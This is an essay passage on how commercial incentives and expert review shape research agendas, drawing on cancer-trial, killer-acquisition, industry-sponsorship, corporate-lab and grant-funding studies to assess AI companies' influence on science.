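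For models that companies have released, the old studies probably overstate an owner's power. A scientist who needed a Cre-lox mouse had no good substitute, but one who dislikes OpenAI's terms can often use a model from Anthropic or Google instead.

A company that rents out a model can change or retire it while a scientist's experiment is under way. DuPont could not alter its mice overnight once a laboratory had a breeding colony. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, an early programming model that shares its name with the company's present coding agent. Researchers complained that published work depended on it, and OpenAI agreed to keep it available through a programme for approved researchers. Scientists who expect such disruptions have a reason to avoid projects that need a model to behave the same way for years.

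DuPont also had no interest in publishing results before geneticists did. AI companies solve open problems themselves, so they may compete with the people who pay to use their models. The mouse study does not measure harm from that kind of competition. Celera did some research of its own, but it is only a partial parallel.

AI models, however, reach far more people than engineered mice. Using the mice requires an animal facility and staff, but a teacher in a town with no university can work on a theorem with an AI model in a browser. Newcomers produced most of the gain in the mouse study, so cheap access to AI might have a similar but larger effect.

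The mouse study's result is compatible with Hao and colleagues' finding that papers using AI cover a slightly narrower range of topics, though the two seem to conflict. The mouse study measured what happened when more people got a tool, while Hao and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that did not. Cheap AI could bring many new people into research and still draw them towards the topics where it works best. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger for the models of 2026.

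### Open-weight models as a partial check

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its maker cannot withdraw or alter a copy that a laboratory already has, and scientists who run the copy on their own machines do not have to send their ideas to a company. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* advises mathematicians to consider whether a non-proprietary or small-scale system would be enough for their task, and adds that preserving the field's values may be worth delayed results.

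The length of the delay depends on how easily others can rebuild the closed model. AlphaFold 3 was easier to rebuild because DeepMind had published a paper on its methods and the OpenFold team could train on more than 300,000 publicly available protein structures. IsoDDE is harder to copy because its makers disclosed so little, and outsiders do not know how much it relies on private data. Gabriele Corso, who helped to create Boltz-2, told Scientific American that he doubts private data was essential and expects open models to match IsoDDE.

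The makers of ESMFold2 say it outperforms AlphaFold 3, and it has produced a free atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures, more than five times as many as AlphaFold's database (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wondered how well the model handles proteins very different from known ones, which the first version of ESMFold did not predict especially well.

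General-purpose frontier models are much harder for scientists to rebuild. Anthropic alone spent billions of dollars on training in 2025, far more than any university department could raise. Scientists who want open weights for such a model have to rely on a company or government that can afford to train one, and a company that releases one model doesn't have to release the next. Large models also need expensive hardware to run, so a mathematician with only a laptop gains little from a free download. Even ESMFold2, which gave biologists a free alternative to Google's model, depended on a technology fortune. It came from Biohub, an institute that Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, created and chose to fund.

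## Commercial incentives in drug, food and corporate laboratory research

Drug companies choose many of the treatments that doctors test on patients, and economists can measure how profit affects those choices because registries record which patients each trial is for. AI companies keep no public record of the problems they considered and rejected. The best evidence of how much commercial incentives can distort research therefore comes from older industries, though it applies to AI only to the extent that the incentives are similar.

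### Why companies test cancer drugs on the sickest patients

A US patent lasts 20 years. Drug companies usually apply for one when they discover a compound, long before they can sell it, so each year of clinical trials leaves them one less year of protected sales. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) investigates whether this leads companies to neglect research that takes a long time.

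Cancer suits the question because the length of a trial depends heavily on how soon the patients die. Regulators usually want evidence that a cancer drug extends life, and a difference in deaths shows up quickly among very ill people. Budish and colleagues describe two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. The trial in men whose cancer had spread to other parts of the body took 3 years, while the trial in men whose cancer had not spread took 18. A company that filed for a patent on the day its trial began would have 17 years of protected sales after the short trial and 2 after the long one. Since 1984, US law has let some companies recover up to five years, which would raise the 2 years to 7. A company paid for the short trial, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

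Managers who care too much about the next few years' profits would avoid long trials even if patents never expired. Budish and colleagues cannot tell how much of the neglect of long trials comes from this impatience and how much from patent law.

Researchers sorted cancer patients into 201 groups by the organ affected and how far the disease had spread at diagnosis, then counted the trials open to each group between 1973 and 2011. A five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread widely, about 6,000 were open to patients whose cancer was still in one place, and only about 500 were for cancer prevention.

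### What blood cancers reveal about the cause

These counts do not show that slow trials cause the neglect, because early cancers might be harder to treat, or their patients less willing to try new drugs. To separate these explanations, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and other blood cancers, for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measure that stands in for survival. Doctors can count blood cells to see whether a leukaemia drug is working, without waiting for survival results. In a sample of approved drugs, 92 percent of those for blood cancers had relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with 53 percent of the others.

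Blood cancers, where trials can use a quicker measure, had about twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate, and blood cancers with good survival had no shortage of trials. The quicker measure should make no difference if difficult science or weak demand explained the neglect. Among cancers with very poor survival, blood cancers had about as many trials as the others, as expected if speed is the cause, because trials on those patients are quick anyway. This similarity also makes it less likely that blood cancers are simply easier to study.

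Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, especially among cancers with already fairly good survival. Budish and colleagues calculate that if other cancers had kept pace, their five-year survival rates would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. In their data, raising that rate from 0 to 100 percent corresponds to 8.1 more years of life, so the average patient lost 0.132 × 8.1 = 1.07 years. That comes to about 890,000 life-years for all US patients diagnosed in 2003.

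The estimate is very uncertain. At $100,000 per life-year, the loss comes to $89 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion, or 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years. The figure measures the loss from slow trials, whoever pays for them. A funder who cared only about patients would also start fewer trials that take 18 years, so profit can't be blamed for the whole loss.

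### How much of the neglect is commercial

The comparison between public and private funders is more relevant to AI. Where five-year survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer privately funded ones. About two-thirds of the bias towards quick trials therefore appears even without a profit motive, presumably because grant panels also prefer quick results.

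The difference between funders could be larger or smaller than it looks. Public funders may deliberately fill gaps that companies leave, in which case the comparison exaggerates how much the two differ in what they want. They may also often test new uses for companies' existing drugs, as Budish and colleagues suggest, which would make public research more like private research. The registry also names a funder for only about half the trials. The evidence is clearest for trials that lasted more than 20 years, where essentially all of the about 120 with a known funder were publicly funded.

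The history of cancer prevention fits this pattern. The six drugs that US regulators had approved to prevent cancer each relied for approval on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials. Makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for example, could show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, without waiting for cancers to develop.

Company managers decided which private trials to run, but replacing them with cancer specialists would probably have changed little. A specialist responsible for the company's profits would face the same 20-year patent limit. Changing the incentive might do more, and Budish and colleagues suggest starting the period of protection when a drug reaches the market.

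A Lean proof gives AI companies a quick check, much like the blood count in the cancer case. The blood count, though, drew research towards patients whom companies would otherwise have neglected, and those patients seem to have lived longer. So a quick measure need not narrow research if it tracks the goal closely and covers work that people would otherwise avoid. Lean fails the second condition because it does not cover explanation.

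The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, established that high blood pressure and cholesterol are major risks for heart disease. Drug companies could then test heart drugs by measuring their effect on either. No single company had much reason to fund the study, because its rivals would have gained as much from it. Similarly, an AI company that worked out how to measure mathematical understanding would help all its competitors.

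A drug company that starts one large trial may have to give up another, so drug trials are more like experiments that compete for compute inside AI companies than attempts to prove theorems that take little compute. An AI company's lead over its rivals may also work like a patent that is about to expire. If a rival will catch up in six months, a project that takes five gives the company only a month's advantage. This is an inference from the drug evidence, and nobody has measured the effect in AI.

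### Companies that buy rival drugs and stop them

Drug companies sometimes have a reason to end a promising project that could compete with a drug they already sell. Questcor sold Acthar, a drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions, which had no US competitor. In 2013 Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic drug that might have competed with Acthar, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, accused Questcor of blocking a challenge to its monopoly.

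In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies, before and after any change of owner, to find out how common such purchases are. They call an acquisition overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease in the same way. After adjusting for differences between drugs, they estimate that 13.4 percent of overlapping projects showed signs of development in a given year, compared with 17.5 percent of other acquired projects. This means overlapping projects were 23.4 percent less likely to continue.

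To estimate how many buyers meant to end the project, they assume that a fraction n of overlapping acquisitions are "killer acquisitions", after which development always stops. The rest continue at the normal rate:

13.4 = n × 0 + (1 − n) × 17.5

This gives n = 23.4 percent. Overlapping projects made up 22.7 percent of all acquired projects, so killer acquisitions were about 5.3 percent of the total, or 46 a year. If the normal rate is instead 19.9 percent, the rate for projects that nobody bought, killer acquisitions rise to 7.4 percent of the total, or 63 a year.

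Cunningham and colleagues found evidence against three innocent reasons a buyer might have for stopping a project. They saw the same pattern when the target had just one drug, so it can't be explained only by buyers keeping the best of several. Buyers do not seem to have wanted the scientists more than the drug, since only 22 percent of the inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did went on to file about 30 percent fewer patents. Nor do buyers seem to have bought failing projects cheaply, since they paid no less for overlapping projects than for others.

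Other evidence suggests that some buyers acquired competing projects in order to stop them. Deals for projects that overlapped with the buyer's own drugs bunched just below the price at which companies had to notify the FTC, while other deals did not. Buyers also stopped overlapping projects more often when they had few competitors or a long time left on their own patents, which is when a new drug would cost them most. These patterns don't prove the motive in any single case, but together they are hard to explain as routine project cuts.

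The effect on research as a whole is less clear. Some people may start drug companies hoping a larger one will buy them, and a ban on such purchases would discourage them. They may also choose to develop drugs similar to existing ones, which attract such buyers more. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that without overlapping acquisitions, about 13 more projects a year would continue, a rise of roughly 4 percent.

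This is a poor parallel for open problems in mathematics, because no AI company loses sales when somebody else proves a theorem, and buying one team does not stop others from working on the same problem. None of the mathematicians' main complaints in 2026 was of this kind. The parallel is closer for AI products. Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Are ‘Killer Acquisitions’ by Tech Giants a Real Threat to Competition?* describes a US executive order that cited Cunningham and colleagues' paper and raised the same worry about the largest technology platforms. But patents protect software ideas less well than they protect drugs, so engineers who dislike what a buyer does with their project can often leave and start again. The owner of a drug patent can keep everyone else from selling the drug for years.

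### How sponsors change the questions scientists ask

Food and tobacco companies have influenced research they did not carry out themselves. A sponsor can influence a study's answer, for example by keeping an unwelcome result from publication. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* distinguishes this "funding effect" from a shift in the research agenda. Sponsors can shift the agenda by funding research on some questions and not others, even if every study is honest. In November 2018, a month after Canada legalised cannabis, two Canadian universities announced research chairs sponsored by cannabis companies. Their topics included cannabis as medicine and its possible role in reducing opioid overdoses, which are reasonable subjects that a cannabis company would also want studied.

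In the same year, Alice Fabbri, Lisa Bero and colleagues published a scoping review of how sponsors shape research agendas. A scoping review summarises existing research without combining the results into a single estimate. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) lists tobacco, pharmaceutical, food, mining, chemical and alcohol companies among those the review covered. The review included 36 studies. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour products, processes or activities it can sell. Seven used companies' internal documents to study their strategies, and ten used surveys or interviews with researchers.

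Medical companies tend to fund research on drugs and devices, while food companies prefer research on single nutrients to research on dietary patterns, according to Fabbri in Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*. A food company can add a nutrient to its products, but it makes no direct profit from a good overall diet, as Bero explained in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023).

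Some sponsors go further and pay for what Bero calls "distracting research", which draws attention away from the harm their products do. Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. Research funded by the gambling industry tends to look for psychological or genetic traits that make some people prone to addiction. Five tobacco companies funded the Center for Indoor Air Research, whose peer-reviewed projects examined subjects such as fumes from carpets and whether office plants improve the air. None of them focused on second-hand smoke. The centre funded projects on that subject without peer review, and the results appeared in court cases. Michaels told the same National Academies workshop that the tobacco industry also had its own newsletter for doctors, with stories such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men".

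Sponsors chose which studies to pay for, and scientists applied for the money voluntarily. Many of these scientists were experts in the field and may have found the questions interesting. Their scientific training did not keep sponsors' interests from shaping the research agenda here.

### How strong the evidence on sponsorship is

There is good evidence that sponsors prefer certain questions, but it does not show how much research the public lost. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri's group, in which 40 percent of projects sponsored by the food industry were about lack of exercise and 10 percent were about highly processed food. Those percentages mean little without the figures for other funders, because if public funders divided their money the same way, sponsorship would not have changed which topics were studied.

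Researchers also disagree about how often industry involvement shifts the research agenda. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies of universities' work with industry found no significant effect, and that earlier studies on both sides relied on surveys, interviews or single cases. Surveys and interviews are weak tests because scientists may not notice what influences them. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of researchers' views, warns that its material consists of opinions. Governments that fund research can also have an interest in the outcome, and ESWI's *How governments influence public health research* summarises a review of how they influence the academic research they become involved in.

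Cambridge University Press' *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda* accepts that companies naturally fund what interests them, but argues that public health experts must keep questioning what such research is worth to the public. There is good reason to do so even when others remain free to fund other topics and sponsored studies replace nothing. Suppose public funders pay for 50 studies of sugar and 50 of exercise, and a drinks company adds 100 studies of exercise. The number of sugar studies stays the same, but their share of the research falls from a half to a quarter, and a busy official who judges by volume may conclude that exercise matters more than sugar.

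For AI, the risk is greatest in research on how the products affect people. Strauss and colleagues' sample had no work on chatbot addiction. If AI companies start to fund such work, the gambling research suggests checking that studies of which users are vulnerable, though useful, do not crowd out studies of how the product's design keeps people talking.

Much of what outsiders know about the tobacco industry's plans comes from documents that lawsuits forced companies to release. Outsiders have seen far fewer internal documents from AI companies, so they mostly have to judge those companies by what they publish.

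### Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and the price of protection

Company laboratories also produced some of the most important research of the twentieth century. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, list the transistor, the laser and the first computer with a graphical interface among the laboratories' results. The managers who paid for this work did not always know what uses it would have.

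Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which controlled most of the US telephone system until 1984. Regulators let AT&T recover much of its research spending through telephone charges, so a product manager had little reason to cut work that might take 20 years to pay off. Bell Labs scientists invented the transistor in 1947. A year later Claude Shannon, a mathematician there, published the theory of information on which digital communication depends. In the 1960s Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were using a Bell Labs radio antenna when they found the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, a discovery with no obvious use to a telephone company.

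Telephone customers paid for this freedom, and most of them could not switch to a cheaper company. In 1956 the government made AT&T license its existing patents to others, so much of the benefit went to companies that had not paid for the research. This was good for the public, but few companies without a monopoly could have afforded it. After the government broke up AT&T, the laboratory lost most of its protection.

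Xerox protected its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) by funding it with profits from copiers and opening it in California in 1970, across the country from the company's headquarters and main factories. PARC's researchers soon built a personal computer with windows and a mouse, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from the idea. Arora and colleagues think companies often fail to profit from a discovery when it belongs to an industry far from their own. PARC's other famous invention, the laser printer, supports this, since printing was close to copying and Xerox built a large business on it.

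PARC's distance from the rest of Xerox protected its scientists, but it probably also made it harder for them to persuade the company. This mattered less to society than to Xerox's shareholders, since people got graphical computers anyway. Xerox therefore paid for research whose scientific value far exceeded its value to the company.

### Why large companies published less science

To measure what happened to corporate science after its best years, Arora and colleagues matched more than 4,000 listed American companies to 452,297 scientific articles that their employees wrote or co-wrote between 1980 and 2006. Companies already publishing in the early 1980s averaged about 19 articles a year each, and about 14 a decade later. Articles in the most influential journals fell by about a third, while those in the least influential hardly changed. The total fell in most industries, but not in drugs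 or energy.

IBM shows the change clearly:

| | Early 1980s | 1992 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific articles | 594 | 1,212 | 602 |
| Patents | 384 | 853 | 3,626 |

In 1989 IBM began requiring its scientists to earn 25 to 50 percent of their reward points from patents. This is another example of the multitask problem, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of articles from IBM kept rising for three more years.

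Investors also seem to have come to value science less. Arora and colleagues estimate that one more article added about $900,000 to an established company's stock market value in the 1980s and about $295,000 a decade later, while the value of patents held up. Companies that bought other firms also stopped paying extra for those firms' scientific publications.

This fall in value suggests that companies cut back partly because they were getting less benefit from doing science themselves. If research had only become more expensive, the results they already owned would have risen in value, as existing houses do when building costs rise. Patents cited science at least as often as before, so it had not become less useful in general. But companies had less need to make discoveries themselves because they could increasingly buy inventions from universities and start-ups.

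Companies may instead have done as much science as before but kept it secret. Arora and colleagues doubt this, because a secretive company would mainly hide practical results, whereas publications in top journals fell most. Government statistics also show that research fell from 28 percent of corporate research and development in 1985 to 21 percent in 2009. Arora and colleagues have weaker evidence on the deeper causes of the decline. In an earlier version of the work, they linked it to globalisation and to companies concentrating on fewer lines of business, but in the published version they treat these as possibilities that still need testing.

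Managers cut research in response to the market, and Arora and colleagues think the managers judged it correctly. Whether society lost depends on how well universities and start-ups replaced the old laboratories. They may have replaced them only partly, because some projects need both many kinds of science and a large company's resources.

### Whether AI companies will follow the same path

Meta's cuts to its fundamental research group in 2025 look like a late example of the same decline. But AI companies have a stronger reason to keep doing basic research than IBM or Xerox had. The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that a company with a broad range of technology can expect to use whatever its scientists discover. One AI model can serve lawyers, programmers and biologists, so almost any improvement to it has customers. This gives a company a reason to do research on AI itself, but not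 to care whether anyone understands a theorem its model has proved.

An article in the Chinese publication Caixin (2019) predicted that hiring many machine-learning experts would not restore corporate research to its former glory. It predicted that companies would pursue easy gains, such as better auctions and advertising, and keep relying on universities for new ideas. The article was too pessimistic about what companies would discover, since their models now prove theorems that universities could not. It was partly right that companies would rely on universities for ideas, because most of the problems those models solved whose origin can be traced came from academic mathematicians.

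AI companies also lack the protection AT&T had. Their customers can switch to a rival, and their investors may not always accept heavy spending on research as they do now. If investors stop accepting it, projects with distant or uncertain benefits will be most at risk. Arora and colleagues' way of measuring a retreat from research would work less well for AI, because policies such as Google DeepMind's embargo can reduce publications even if scientists do as much research as before.

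### How closely these cases match AI

In the cancer data, public funders paid for much of the slow research that companies avoided. Universities cannot easily do the research that companies avoid when it needs a frontier model, so a bias of similar size would probably do more harm there. They can do more of it in mathematics, because a person can still develop a theory with little equipment.

Competition between funders helps only if they want different things. Coca-Cola's rivals also sell sugary drinks, so a dozen drinks companies might neglect the same question. AI companies compete fiercely to solve famous problems, but they all benefit from research that makes AI look useful. The AI entries in the table are rough judgements because nobody has measured these things for AI companies as economists have for drugs.

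| Case | Time until it pays off for the funder | Ease of measuring success | Competing funders | Public alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | Years, sometimes decades | Slow if the measure is survival, quicker with a surrogate endpoint | Many companies | Strong; about three-quarters of trials with a known funder were public |
| Rival drugs bought and stopped | Immediate, because existing sales are safe | Easy to see that a project has stopped, hard to know what it was worth | Few in the markets most affected | Weak once the buyer owns the patent |
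| Food and tobacco | Often short, through sales, policy or court cases | Easy to count studies, hard to see which ones are missing | Several, with similar interests | Government and charity funding |
| Corporate laboratories | Often decades, and sometimes another company profits | Hard for basic science, easier for patents | Many companies | Universities, and start-ups that build on their work |
| AI on open problems | Days, through publicity | Easy for a precise statement, hard for understanding | A few AI companies | Universities, mostly with weaker models |
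| Research inside AI companies | Months for product work, unknown for much safety work | Easy for benchmarks, hard for safety | A few AI companies | Weak where the work needs a frontier model |

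## When experts misdirect research and managers choose better

Commercial incentives harm a research agenda only if the people who would otherwise set it would choose better. Critics of the AI companies mostly assume that domain experts would choose better. Economists have tested this assumption most thoroughly in medical research, because public funders send proposals to panels of scientists and keep the scores. Nobody has run a comparable test in mathematics or AI.

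### How experts mark unfamiliar ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals for work on diseases of the hormone system. The organisers recruited 142 accomplished scientists at the school, some of whom had never worked on these diseases, and gave each of them 15 randomly assigned proposals to mark from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals. Because the proposals were assigned at random, differences in their quality cannot explain why specialists and outsiders gave different marks.

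Evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal gave it about one point less than those whose research was farthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more faults. They found no extra penalty for proposals that were both new and close to the evaluator's own work, which counts against self-interest as the explanation, since a scientist who wanted to hold back rivals would presumably be hardest on those proposals.

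The researchers measured novelty using the subject keywords that a librarian had assigned to each proposal. A typical proposal had 12 keywords, which make 66 pairs, and it counted as more novel if more of those pairs had never appeared in the medical literature. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored badly. On a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points below the least novel one.

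The result on novelty is less secure than the one on specialists, because researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to proposals. Boudreau and colleagues instead adjusted for topic, length and the applicant's record, but they had the necessary data only for applicants from the school itself. They also could not observe how good the ideas were. Very unusual ideas may be worse on average, which would make the low marks fair.

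If the experts did misjudge new ideas, consulting more of them would not help, because averaging their scores does not remove a mistake they all make. Discussion might even make the mistake worse. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their own scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing favourable ones.

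None of this shows that a manager with no training in the field would choose better. Even the outsiders in the medical school experiment were accomplished medical scientists, and specialists seemed better at telling the strongest proposals apart. The choice of evaluator also mattered a great deal. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals using only the closest experts' marks, the average proposal moved by about 32 places.

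### Better informed about their own field, and biased towards it

The NIH gives out most of its money on the advice of committees of working scientists. One reviewer, whose specialty was neurotoxicology, admitted in a guide for applicants to thinking during meetings that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied how common this attitude is and how much harm it does. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse favouritism with merit. She therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same total number of close reviewers but different numbers of close reviewers who were permanent committee members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones.

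*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), a draft with fuller figures, covers almost 100,000 applications. Each additional close permanent member of the review committee raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, as much as a moderate improvement in the application's quality. But close reviewers also recognised good work more reliably. To check this, Li estimated the quality of rejected applications by counting citations to papers on the same subject that came out soon after the meeting. She could do this because NIH applicants often apply with research that is nearly finished.

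Her model shows why a funder may want advice even when it is biased. Suppose applications in one field are equally likely to be worth 4, 8 or 12, and the funder can always get 9 by spending the money elsewhere. Without advice, it spends the money elsewhere and gets 9. An unbiased specialist would recommend only the applications worth 12, which raises the funder's average to 10. A specialist who privately adds 2 to the value of anything in her own field also recommends those worth 8. The average is then about 9.7, still better than with no advice. If she adds more than 5, she recommends everything, and the funder does best to ignore her.

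NIH reviewers seem to be well short of that point. Li estimates that treating close applicants as strangers would lower the quality of funded research by 2 to 3 percent, and the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the published version's estimate at around 3 percent. This advantage is small, and measuring quality by citations may overstate it. Citations come largely from people in the same field, so a panel that follows its field's fashions will appear to have chosen well.

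Panels can at least predict which projects their colleagues will later cite. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations. The link persisted after adjusting for the applicant's record and institution. However, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) cites a reanalysis of the same data in which scores predicted results only among the best-scoring grants.

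### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Eminent scientists can influence what others study without sitting on any committee. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 leading American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They compared the 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading figures were still alive.

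After a scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the scientist's subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. The increase was largest among the most-cited papers. Non-collaborators published about 38 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent for citations, but no more of the least-cited papers. Most of the additional authors came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on different, more recent literature.

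The dead scientists had apparently not excluded outsiders on purpose. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had served on an NIH funding panel, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, because most of the growth came in subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist. Growth also looked weaker where the dead scientist's collaborators sat on funding panels, though this comparison is less reliable.

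Scientists in a field can therefore neglect good approaches even when they all choose freely. But it is unclear how much this harms science as a whole, because the newcomers did not publish more in total. They moved their effort from other subjects, which may have lost as much as the stars' subfields gained. The stars had also done much to build these subfields. The people who brought in new ideas were scientists too, so the study supports changing which experts decide rather than giving their power to managers.

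Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to fields that are organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where research teams are very small. If mathematicians do avoid problems that a famous colleague dominates, an AI company could be useful by working on them, because a company that runs a model on 4,000 problems has little reason to care whose territory each one is in. This is a conjecture, and the mathematicians who complain about being overtaken would view the same behaviour less favourably.

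### Scientists who have time to fail

How a funder supervises scientists can matter as much as whether scientists or managers choose the topics. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, with similar scientists who relied on ordinary NIH grants. HHMI funds people rather than projects. It appoints them for five years at a time, lets them change direction, is lenient at the first review, and gives those it drops time to wind down their work. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a project the applicant has described in detail.

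HHMI selects very promising scientists, who might have done better anyway, so the economists compared them with winners of prestigious early-career prizes and adjusted for differences in their earlier records. The HHMI scientists went on to publish about 40 percent more papers and nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1 percent. They also published more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. One would expect more successes and more failures if they were taking larger risks.

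HHMI also gives its scientists generous funding and prestige, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of these from the effect of HHMI's patience. HHMI may also have spotted talent that publication records did not show. Still, the result suggests that some of experts' caution comes from their circumstances. A scientist whose next grant depends on steady output can hardly spend five years on a problem that may yield nothing. Doğan's complaint that universities judge people by their publication lists applies here too.

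Companies also differ in how patient they are with research. OpenAI reviewed its superalignment team's compute every quarter, a schedule better suited to a product than to a problem the company had expected to take four years.

### Programme directors who could overrule reviewers

The best direct evidence on managers comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US government agency that funds risky energy technology. Each programme director designs a programme around a technical goal, such as a much cheaper car battery. Outside experts score the proposals, but the director may ignore the scores. The head of the agency nearly always accepts the director's choice, so the directors have what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

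Goldstein and Kearney obtained the scores of 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. For each programme, they worked out which proposals would have won if the agency had funded the same number strictly by average score. Of the 165 projects that had finished, 55 percent would not have been funded under that rule. If the directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been closer to 69 percent. The directors evidently considered the reviews, but they overruled them very often.

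Directors favoured proposals that at least one reviewer loved. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give the same average as three scores of 3, but a director was more likely to fund the proposal that had divided the reviewers. A low score hardly counted against a proposal if another reviewer had given it a high one. Directors were also much more likely to fund a proposal that a reviewer had called "creative" than others with the same average score, though only 2 percent of reviews used the word. These preferences should help unusual ideas that would be rejected on their average score.

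Goldstein and Kearney then looked at whether projects had led to a publication, a patent application or commercial progress, such as private investment. Projects that directors had chosen despite a low average score did about as well as the rest. Those chosen despite one especially harsh review were 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application, but this was one of only two differences among 15 comparisons.

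"About as well" is an imprecise finding with so few projects. For publications, the data fit anything from a 20-point disadvantage for the rescued projects to a 9-point advantage. The long-term successes that would justify risky funding may take decades to appear, and nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have achieved. The paper also discloses that Kearney invests for a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded. The directors clearly chose differently from the reviewers and did no obvious harm, but there is no proof that they chose better.

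The directors were also experts. ARPA-E hires scientists and engineers for three-year terms, so they have no long career at the agency to protect by avoiding risks. Many have the same background as the reviewers they overrule.

Managers did worse in a prestigious NIH programme for young researchers, where staff could depart from the reviewers' ranking. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, found that peer review was better than staff discretion at predicting good science and which researchers would go on to independent careers. The NIH programme and ARPA-E had different aims, which may explain the different results. A fellowship programme is meant to pick people who will succeed, whereas ARPA-E can accept many failures if a few projects transform an industry.

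Managers may also leave their discretion unused. The National Science Foundation, another large US funder, once let its staff award small exploratory grants with less bureaucracy than usual. According to the Good Science Project, a group that campaigns to reform science funding, evaluators judged these grants highly successful, but staff spent only about 0.6 percent of the agency's budget on them when they could have spent 5 percent. Staff who expect to stay at an agency for decades may see little to gain from a grant that could embarrass them, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

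Managers who can overrule reviewers to back a creative idea can also overrule them for worse reasons. Supporters of peer review value it partly because it resists political pressure. In *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?*, Ginexi, who spent 22 years as an NIH programme officer, warns that the principle of scientists deciding what to fund is now "being fundamentally restructured". In a company, the pressure is more likely to come from a product launch or a share sale.

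### The bet on larger language models

Defenders of company managers can most easily point to the development of large language models. From about 2019, OpenAI spent heavily on the idea that language models would keep improving as they grew and learned from more text. In 2020 it released GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than the model it had announced the year before.

Many specialists doubted that scaling up existing techniques would lead very far. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey, Julian Michael and colleagues asked more than 300 published researchers on language and computing whether scaling would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17 percent agreed that it would. The researchers had guessed that 47 percent of their colleagues would agree, so they were more sceptical as a group than they realised. If they had voted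 on the research agenda, they would probably have put much less money into scaling.

The people who made the bet were mostly researchers too. Ilya Sutskever had helped build the image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. Dario Amodei was then OpenAI's head of research. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, published measurements with Amodei and other OpenAI colleagues showing that language models' errors fell smoothly as size, data and computing power increased. Richard Sutton, a professor in Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had argued in a 2019 essay that methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

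The doubters did not all work at universities (LeCun was at Meta), so this was a disagreement among experts, not one between business and academia.

Managers did contribute something that a panel of specialists probably would not have. Sam Altman raised the money, including $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and committed it to a minority view before the evidence was conclusive. This resembles what ARPA-E's directors do when they back a proposal that only one reviewer is enthusiastic about. Altman had to judge which experts to believe, and some of those who held the minority view worked with him.

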